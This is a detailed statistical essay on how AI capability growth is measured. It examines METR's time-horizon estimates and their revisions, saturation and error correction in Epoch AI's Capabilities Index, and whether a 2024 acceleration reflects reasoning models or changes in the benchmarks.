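GPT-3.5's horizon is the hardest of the three to estimate. The model solves nearly all the SWAA tasks and almost none from HCAST, so its horizon must lie between the two sets. Few tasks fall in that range, because SWAA tasks mainly take 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mainly take more than four minutes. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Success rates also drop suddenly where the two sets meet, which is one suspected cause of the apparent bend in 2024.

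METR also timed the two sets differently. For SWAA, METR's own staff used a web page that started the clock after the general instructions, while the clock for HCAST included the time spent reading them. After watching recordings of 50 attempts, mainly on HCAST-style tasks, the researchers found that people spent 25% to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task might contain as little as two and a half minutes of actual work.

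Even so, GPT-2's exact time horizon has a limited effect on the long-run trend. In a series like METR's, with three models from before 2023 and ten from 2023 to early 2025, doubling or halving GPT-2's horizon would change the doubling time by roughly 12 days.

### A later starting date

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the trend to models from 2023 onwards without the SWAA tasks. The doubling time fell from 207 days to 172, so growth was about 20% faster, although the difference is within the margin of error.

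This comparison removes the early models and the short tasks together. The early models probably matter more, because METR (2026) reports that dropping the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10% in an analysis that starts with GPT-4.

By January 2026, METR had horizons for 33 models on the original 170 tasks, so growth can be compared over different periods with the tasks held fixed. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The figure from the 2019 start was only slightly shorter than the paper's 207 days, and part of that change may come from revised estimates rather than later models (o3's horizon, for instance, had gone from 110 minutes to 94). The starting year made a much larger difference, so estimates of seven months and under four months may come from the same tasks and models.

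### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also changed the description or the estimated length of 53 others. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let models pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

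METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, all from 2023 or later. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. To get a trend from 2019, METR combined the old estimates for these three models with the new estimates for later ones.

| Fitted period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old values before 2023) |
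| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In METR's new figures, the doubling time since 2023 is about 20% shorter than in the old ones, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, although METR describes the change as 20% more rapid progress. Horizons grew by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the old figures and about 6.9 on the new ones.

The long-run trend barely changed, partly because its earliest points are the same in both versions. The horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell sharply. These models are near the middle of the long-run series but at the start of the series from 2023, so they affect the slope of the 2023 series far more.

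| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

We can separate the effect of the revision from that of new models by comparing the same two models in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months after the first GPT-4 in 2023. Opus 4.5's horizon is 54 times as long as GPT-4's in the original suite (5.7 doublings) and 91 times as long in the new one (6.5 doublings). The doubling time between the two models therefore falls from about 172 days to 151. About four fifths of that change comes from METR's lower estimate for GPT-4, and one fifth from its higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

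METR changed its testing software at the same time, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. For GPT-4o, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Its horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 when METR changed only the software, to 6 when it changed only the tasks, and to 5 when it changed both. For o3, the new software alone lowered the horizon from 94 minutes to 78, while the new tasks alone raised it to 116. The 35% drop for the first GPT-4 comes entirely from the tasks, apart from random variation between runs, because METR tested that model on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

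The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new selection of tasks, and 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the original suite, so the result should have changed less than the interval suggests. METR concludes that the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. It still considers the new suite better overall.

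### The longest tasks

The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. Researchers estimated the length of the rest from informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks, sometimes with an expert's help.

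The gain in precision didn't last. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and most of their lengths are guesses.

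In its March research note, METR recalculated this horizon under several other reasonable assumptions.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

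Counterintuitively, a model's time horizon can fall when it passes more easy tasks. If the fitted curve gives a very easy task a 99.9% chance of success, a single failure counts about three times as heavily against the fit as it would at 90%. Failures on very easy tasks therefore make the curve shallower, so it predicts more failures on easy tasks and more successes on hard ones. This moves the 50% point, which is the time horizon, towards longer tasks. If the model passes those easy tasks instead, the curve can be steeper and the horizon shorter.

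About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 40%, or nearly five hours, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 nearly always passed four of these, while its predecessor usually failed several of the five. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

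The noise correction adjusts for errors in the human times. By METR's estimate, 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many that are shorter than recorded, and a strong model that passes them gets too much credit. METR added artificial noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which capped all lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

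A bias in the opposite direction comes from METR counting only the people who finished a task. Often fewer than half finish the longest tasks, and those who do tend to be faster than the rest, so the recorded lengths may be too short. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons were 28% to 47% longer. Kwa and colleagues had already warned of this bias, but they left out failures because many people had given up for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on quickly.

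ErnestScribbler's doubling times are much more stable than the horizons, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, and growth would look too slow.

METR's task suite could not measure Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated and said that it needed longer tasks.

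### The November 2026 update

METR added such tasks in its next revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's evidence on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Growth on a revised suite can look faster or slower than before depending on the earlier figure used for comparison, since Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for models from 2023 onward and 89 days for models from 2024 onward. We can attribute a change to the new tasks only if the models and the starting date stay the same, as in the comparison between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

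According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Errors in METR's estimates of these task lengths would affect the growth rate as well as the latest horizons, because only strong models can pass such tasks. For example, if one model has a horizon of four minutes and a later one has a horizon of 16 hours, they are 7.9 doublings apart. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the models are only 6.9 doublings apart, and a doubling time of 131 days becomes 150 days.

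Other new tasks are open-ended and require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider a single one useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. (Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the later one for models from 2023.)

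### Ten times longer, but how much harder?

A trend in time horizons also depends on how human time relates to difficulty for a model. METR's equation assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They replaced ln t in the equation with a curve that can rise at different speeds but never fall, and used the same curve for every model.

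The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps are the same size on METR's chart. The time people spend reading instructions may partly explain the flat stretch, since it lengthens short tasks without making them harder.

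To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. The curve did better than a straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one for each model, and this didn't improve the predictions. In its March note, it called human time a very imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for a model. It also listed a separate estimate of that difficulty among the improvements it hadn't yet made.

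Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. So METR's chart may show ability on these tasks well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line. Another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with task length, among tasks that take people weeks would make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement, while a steep stretch would make real progress look smaller.

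### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common objection to the suite is that its tasks are too tidy. A program can score them all, nobody else is working on the same problem, and little changes unless the model changes it. METR's main answer comes from the 2025 paper, in which Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or a mistake that can't be undone. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. But models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

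This is fair evidence that messiness lowers the horizon without changing the doubling time, at least within the range METR tested. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The judgement tasks of November 2026 begin to cover that range.

Another objection is that a task's length depends on who does it. METR gave several problems from its own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, so Kwa and colleagues suggest reading the horizon as the working time of a capable person who is new to the project. The horizon would be several times shorter if it were measured in an experienced employee's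 working time.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam used models' ECI scores to extrapolate METR's trend for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated values are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly 22 months if horizons double every 131 days. Some of that gap may come from extrapolating beyond what METR measured, and some from the companies' work being messier and their employees knowing their own code.

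A constant gap would not change the doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. A growing gap would contradict METR's finding that messier tasks show the same trend, but Naam's argument relies on four months of data from one company.

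## What happens to the estimate when the best models saturate the tests?

METR's task suite became less informative once the best models could do nearly all of it, and a capability index has the same weakness. To estimate a new model's capability, an index needs benchmarks on which the model gets some questions right and some wrong, so it postpones saturation only until it runs out of such benchmarks.

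Claude Fable 5.2, which has the record ECI of 174, is already beyond the useful range of many tests. The ECI's equation predicts that a model at 174 will score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. If the model's true ECI were 180, its expected score on ARC-AGI would be less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

The supply of harder tests therefore has to keep up with the models. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, scores rise from 10% to 90% over about 21 ECI points, which frontier models cross in about 1.6 years at 13 points a year. Epoch AI requires four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. If every benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, someone would have to introduce at least two or three suitable ones a year to keep four in range, and more if testers don't run every model on every benchmark. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no ECI, so the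 index could temporarily leave out the strongest model.

Indices for a single field saturate sooner because they draw on fewer tests. For its separate scores in areas such as mathematics and software, Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks with scores between 5% and 95%. Developers can also add their own tests. Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview with a version of the ECI that combined internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method.

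In the simplified sensor model described earlier, a score of 50% on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. If one model scores 50% and another scores 95% thirteen months later, the estimated growth rate is about 13 points a year, with an error of nearly 4 points. If a harder test measured the second model's ECI as precisely as the first's, the error would be about 1 point a year.

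The ±4 figure probably overstates the random noise, because real scores scatter less near the maximum than the sensor model assumes. If the noise shrinks as Epoch AI's current method assumes, the error at 95% is about 1.7 points. But some errors, most clearly those from faulty questions, don't shrink near the top of the range.

### When the highest possible score is below 100%

A correct answer can be marked wrong if the question has a wrong answer key or a misprinted condition. If this happens on 10% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect model scores 90%, and someone who assumes the maximum is 100% will think the model can still improve.

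The table shows five models separated by equal steps in capability. The benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination (α) of 1, and no model gets credit for the faulty tenth of its questions. The estimates come from the ECI's equation with a ceiling of 100%.

| True capability | Score on sound questions | Raw score | Estimated capability | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | −0.20 | – |
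| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 2.03 | 0.24 |

In this example, the models improve at a steady rate, but their measured gains shrink from 0.85 to 0.24. However strong later models become, their estimates on this benchmark can't exceed 2.20, the value for a raw score of 90%. Adding questions wouldn't help if a tenth of them were still faulty. In a real fit, a lower α for the benchmark could hide part of the slowdown, but it would misplace the weaker models.

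The remedy is to rescale the scores. In a separate index built from the WeirdML tasks, Epoch AI corrects for guessing and for a lower ceiling at the same time:

corrected score = (s − g)/(m − g)

Here, s is the raw score, g is the guessing rate, and m is the highest score a model can reach. Any negative result becomes zero. With g = 0 and m = 0.9, the raw scores in the table turn back into the scores on sound questions, and the estimates are right again.

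FrontierMath needed a much larger correction. Epoch AI reports error rates of 43% in the main tiers of the first version and 40% in Tier 4, so it rescales Tier 4 scores as if the maximum were 60%. The index also includes a second version of the benchmark. If a model has scores on both, only the new score counts, but models tested only on the first version still depend on the correction.

That correction assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty problem, which may be too strict. A problem can contain an error and still lead most solvers to the expected answer. With a ceiling of 60%, a raw score of 45% on the old Tier 4 becomes a corrected score of 75%. If models could still get credit for half of the faulty problems, the ceiling would be 80% and the corrected score only 56%. At an α of 0.2 per ECI point, roughly the steepness that the two sensor readings imply, the difference is about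 four ECI points, or four months of progress.

Overcorrecting does more damage near the top. Suppose all the questions in the table's benchmark were sound, but the index assumed a ceiling of 90%. The model with a true capability of 2 would score 88%. The correction would raise that to 98%, making its estimated capability 3.8. The next model's corrected score would be 106%, which is impossible at any capability. Steady progress can therefore look like a slowdown when the error rate is unknown, or like an acceleration when it is overestimated.

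### New benchmarks start at the floor

Harder benchmarks solve the saturation problem only once models can do some of their tasks. Until then, nearly all scores are close to zero, and the benchmarks' difficulty is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think this probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks in their data.

A near-zero score can come from either a moderately hard benchmark with a steep curve or a much harder one with a shallow curve. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 5% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 164 if its curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's (α = 0.21), but 187 if its curve is as shallow as WeirdML's (α = 0.08).

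Testing weaker models hardly helps. A model at 145 has an expected score of 1.8% on the steep benchmark and 3.4% on the shallow one, or about one correct answer versus two on a 50-question test.

Uncertainty about the benchmark's difficulty does little harm while models score near the floor, because those scores have little influence on the models' capability estimates. It matters when a new model scores 50%, since the model's capability should then equal the benchmark's difficulty. On this evidence alone, the model's capability could be 164 or 187, a gap equal to well over a year and a half of progress. Results on other benchmarks would normally resolve this uncertainty, but if the new model has saturated all the older ones, those results show only that it is strong.

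If the fit overestimates a test's difficulty, it will tend to overestimate the new model's capability too. When more models score in the middle of the range, the fit can estimate the curve more precisely, and both estimates fall. The latest points on a trend are so especially likely to change, even though the oldest models have the largest errors overall. In a series of seven frontier models released half a year apart, overestimating only the last one by five points would raise the fitted growth rate by about one point a year. Revisions can also raise a model's estimate, as happened with GPT-6 Astra.

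### The switch to a Bayesian model

A fit that returns a single best value for each model doesn't show this kind of uncertainty, so readers have to rely on the error bars. Ho and colleagues calculated theirs by moving one model's estimated capability at a time until the total error of the fit rose by 5%, and they did the same for each benchmark's difficulty. The bars were longer where the data were weak, but the method doesn't link 5% to a particular probability, and choosing 10% would have made every bar longer. Moving one value at a time also doesn't show how errors in capabilities, difficulties and discriminations depend on one another.

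Before the switch, Epoch AI published ECI scores with 90% confidence intervals. o3 scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and o1-mini scored 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0). The intervals came from a frequentist method, one that judges a procedure by how often it would be right over many repetitions. Such intervals don't directly give the probability that one model is better than another.

The Bayesian method that Barry introduced in November 2026 starts from priors, which describe how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the scores, and updates them with the data. It produces many possible sets of capabilities, difficulties and discriminations, in which sets that explain the scores better appear more often. Epoch AI now reports the average of a model's capability across these sets as the model's ECI, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval.

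Most of the priors are weak. Any capability or difficulty between −50 and 50 on the raw scale is equally plausible. The prior for discrimination, α, is more informative because the method uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much discrimination usually varies. If a new benchmark has only near-zero scores, the method therefore assumes that its discrimination is about the same as the others' until better data arrive. The benchmark's difficulty can still be very uncertain, but the intervals for the models that depend on it now include that uncertainty.

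The new method also gives high scores more influence. Least squares assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, so a score of 95% has about 4% of the influence of a score of 50%. The Bayesian model estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes less noise near both ends of the score range, so a score of 95% has about 20% of the influence of a score of 50%. This makes better use of nearly saturated tests but makes the index more sensitive to errors in their assumed ceilings.

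Tim H found that the results depend on how the method handles scores of 100%, which reflects a similar problem. A perfect score shows that a model's capability is well above a benchmark's difficulty but sets no upper limit on it. The method replaces 100% with 99.9%, which effectively adds a limit. Suppose a model's only score is 100% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and mid-range scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points, the central value in Epoch AI's prior. The best-fitting capability is then about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. It would be 17 points above if the method used 99% instead, and 23 points above if it used 99.99%. The four-score rule would exclude this model, but perfect scores affect the estimates for models that meet the rule in the same way.

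The switch barely moved the scores of strong models, so it had little effect on the measured trend. It had a larger effect on how models can be compared. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Two models' separate intervals aren't enough to calculate the probability that one is better than the other, because the models share many sources of error. For example, two models might be three points apart, each with a standard error of two points. If their errors are independent, the higher-scoring model has about an 86% chance of being better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same uncertain benchmarks affect both models, the chance is about 99%, even though the intervals are the same.

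The fixed distance between the anchors enlarges errors for the top models as well as for early ones. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, so if the fit underestimates the distance between the anchors by 10%, that lead will come out almost three points too large. Measuring the newest models precisely against one another won't correct this error.

### Reading how models solved the easy questions

Better statistics can't recover information that the scores don't contain. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests another source of information, transcripts that record how a model solved each task, including its reasoning, messages and tool use. Two models can both answer a question correctly even though one works efficiently and the other struggles.

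To test this idea, the researchers simulated saturation with past models. They divided releases into half-year periods and used models from one period as references to predict the capabilities of models from the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct answers to these questions. The researchers measured the new models' actual capabilities separately, by fitting an IRT model to the harder questions.

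The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The most successful method had an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed greater capability. It then converted these judgements into estimates using reference models whose capabilities were known. The baseline gave every new model the average capability of the reference models, since all the scores on saturated questions were identical. The table gives the mean squared errors on the paper's own capability scale.

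| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the overall error by a factor of 5.3 and the typical error from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. The other methods, which scored transcripts one at a time or used features such as their length, had overall errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline across the four fields.

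The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that new models are no better than the average model of the previous half-year. When capabilities are rising, that estimate is usually too low. Extending the past trend might have removed some of the same error, and the main comparison doesn't show how much the transcripts would improve on that. Better evidence that the judges detect real differences is that their errors didn't grow as the new models moved further beyond the strongest reference model, while the errors of all the other methods did.

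Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning, and hiding that reasoning more than tripled the error in science, coding and cybersecurity. Companies usually don't publish the full reasoning of their best models, so the researchers tested pairwise judging on six closed models in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six.

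The method was less reliable when the researchers repeated the test on earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten cases. The worst failure came in early 2025, when the new models included the first reasoning models but none of the reference models were reasoning models. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, and that reduction could be due to chance.

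This kind of failure distorts growth estimates more than an equal error for every model would. The judges underestimated only the new kind of model, so an index based on their judgements would have missed much of a sharp rise in mathematical capability. The researchers could detect the mistake because they had harder questions to check the predictions against. A fully saturated benchmark would have no such questions, so the error could go unnoticed until someone wrote a harder test.

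## Did progress speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, around the time several measures of AI capability began to rise faster. Ho and colleagues dated the change by fitting a trend line with a breakpoint, a date at which the line can change slope. The best fit had its breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. The researchers had decided to call a change an acceleration only if the growth rate at least doubled, so this one fell just short of their threshold.

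Epoch AI later repeated the analysis using ECI scores for 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It also looked for a break in the trend of METR's time horizon.

| Series | Breakpoint | Growth before | Growth after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2019 | mid-2024 | – | – | about 1.7 |
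| Epoch AI, ECI from December 2021 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, METR's time horizon | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |

Epoch AI calls the third result a 90% acceleration, although the two slopes give 85%. The first and third rows agree closely, since 0.352 and 0.689 units are about 8 and 16 ECI points. But both are based on mostly the same scores, so their agreement mainly shows that the method gives stable results.

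### How to find a breakpoint

Epoch AI started with the 17 models that set a new ECI record when they came out. For each candidate date τ, it fitted

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is the release date. The last term is zero before τ, so the growth rate is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at τ. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

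A line with a break never fits worse than a straight line, because it has two more values to adjust. It still scores better on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra values. The AIC is 43.6 with the break and 48.8 without it (lower is better), which Epoch AI converts to an evidence ratio of 13.5. That ratio is probably too high for so few data points, and the usual small-sample correction to the AIC reduces it to about 4.

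Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. The line with a break had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support some acceleration, but its size is uncertain.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the oldest models. The first three records in the series belong to Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, whose ECI intervals are all at least 27 points wide. GPT-3.5 came out just over three months after the first of them and scores almost 15 points higher, which makes early growth look fast. Fitting the same kind of line to the other 14 records gives growth of about 4 points a year before a break in March 2024 and about 16 after it, a slope ratio of nearly 4. Ho and colleagues also found a higher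 ratio when they left out the early models.

Epoch AI's short summary of the analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, advises caution with ECI estimates from before 2023. YafahEdelman, who worked on the analysis, said in a forum comment that the team uses the older data to check whether a break fits the trend. Without those data, the series would have only about a year of growth before the break.

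### How often the method gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. In a typical set-up, 600 models come out over ten years, and capability rises steadily until 2027, then two, four or eight times as fast. Each model has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the method receives only those scores.

With moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models sped up. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the moderate level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

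The researchers then simulated steady progress with no acceleration. The method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to check against other evidence.

A single detection should therefore change our minds only a little. If the method always detects a real doubling and gives a false alarm 38% of the time, a detection is 2.6 times as likely when progress has doubled as when it hasn't. Someone who thought a doubling had a 50% chance should raise that to 72%, and someone who started at 20% should move to 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, the first person would reach 88%.

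These figures may be too pessimistic for the 2024 break, because more than a year and a half of data follows it, and a slope measured over that long is much less noisy than one measured over a few months. But the simulated benchmarks get harder at a steady pace, so the simulations can't show how often the method would give a false alarm if many new tests of a different kind arrived at once, as may have happened in 2024.

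### The case for reasoning models

In 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning to train their best models, rewarding them for correct answers, and the new reasoning models spent more computing power on each question. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether these changes could explain the acceleration. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML.

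Epoch AI fitted each curve to all the releases up to a certain date, measured its errors in predicting the next six months of releases, then added one more release and repeated the process. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

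The results also held when Epoch AI interpolated between releases to get a value for every day, so more frequent releases can't explain them. But separating reasoning models from other models doesn't isolate a single cause, because training and computing power changed within a few months of each other.

The dates don't seem to fit this explanation. The ECI's breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and even the latest date in its interval is before their release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an essay on LessWrong, raises the same objection about METR's data. The essay's own fit to that data puts the break in February or March 2024.

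The method could cause much of this discrepancy. The fitted line can change slope at the break but can't jump, so if capability jumps, the best fit tends to place the break too early. In the data behind Epoch AI's analysis, a line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models, passes 134.5 points in September 2024 and rises by 6 points a year. A line fitted to the records set by reasoning models starts at 137.6 points on that date and rises by 14 points a year. The second line, extended backwards, meets the first in April 2024, the same month in which Epoch AI found the breakpoint.

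However, part of the rise came before reasoning models. The record ECI rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 5 points in the next seven weeks, when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out. The intervals for these models are 9 to 18 points wide, so this could be noise.

An early rise also appears in METR's data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, more than twice the previous record. Three months later o1-preview reached only 22 minutes, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 30. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that reinforcement learning had already improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programming before developers used the technique to produce long reasoning. If so, this change in training could have sped up progress before the first reasoning models came out.

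METR's data don't date the break precisely enough to test this. When the essay's author removed a random fifth of the models several thousand times, half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024. Analyses agree more that some kind of break improves the fit. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, another LessWrong post, found that lines with a break had a better AIC than either steady exponential growth or a smoothly accelerating curve.

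### The case for a change in the tests

Gregory Lewis offers a different explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. Adding many tests of new models' best skills can make progress look faster, as in the earlier example with knowledge and coding.

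The benchmarks' release dates fit this account well. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list with dates, 22 came out from April 2024 onwards, and only two came out in the year and a half before that. The first of the 22 was OSWorld, a test of computer use, released on 11 April 2024, three days after the breakpoint in Epoch AI's analysis. Such a close match must be a coincidence, since testers also ran older models on newer benchmarks, but the tests in the index did change at about the same time as the trend.

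Lewis also estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without the index's penalty on large values.

Sharper tests would distort the index only if it underestimated their discrimination. If the true ratio of the newer tests' discrimination to that of the older ones is 2 and the index uses 1.5, differences between models on the newer tests will look about a third too large relative to those on the older ones. That could produce a slope ratio of 1.33 with no real acceleration, but not one of 1.85. Changes in the tests could explain the whole increase only if the shift towards reasoning skills also contributed.

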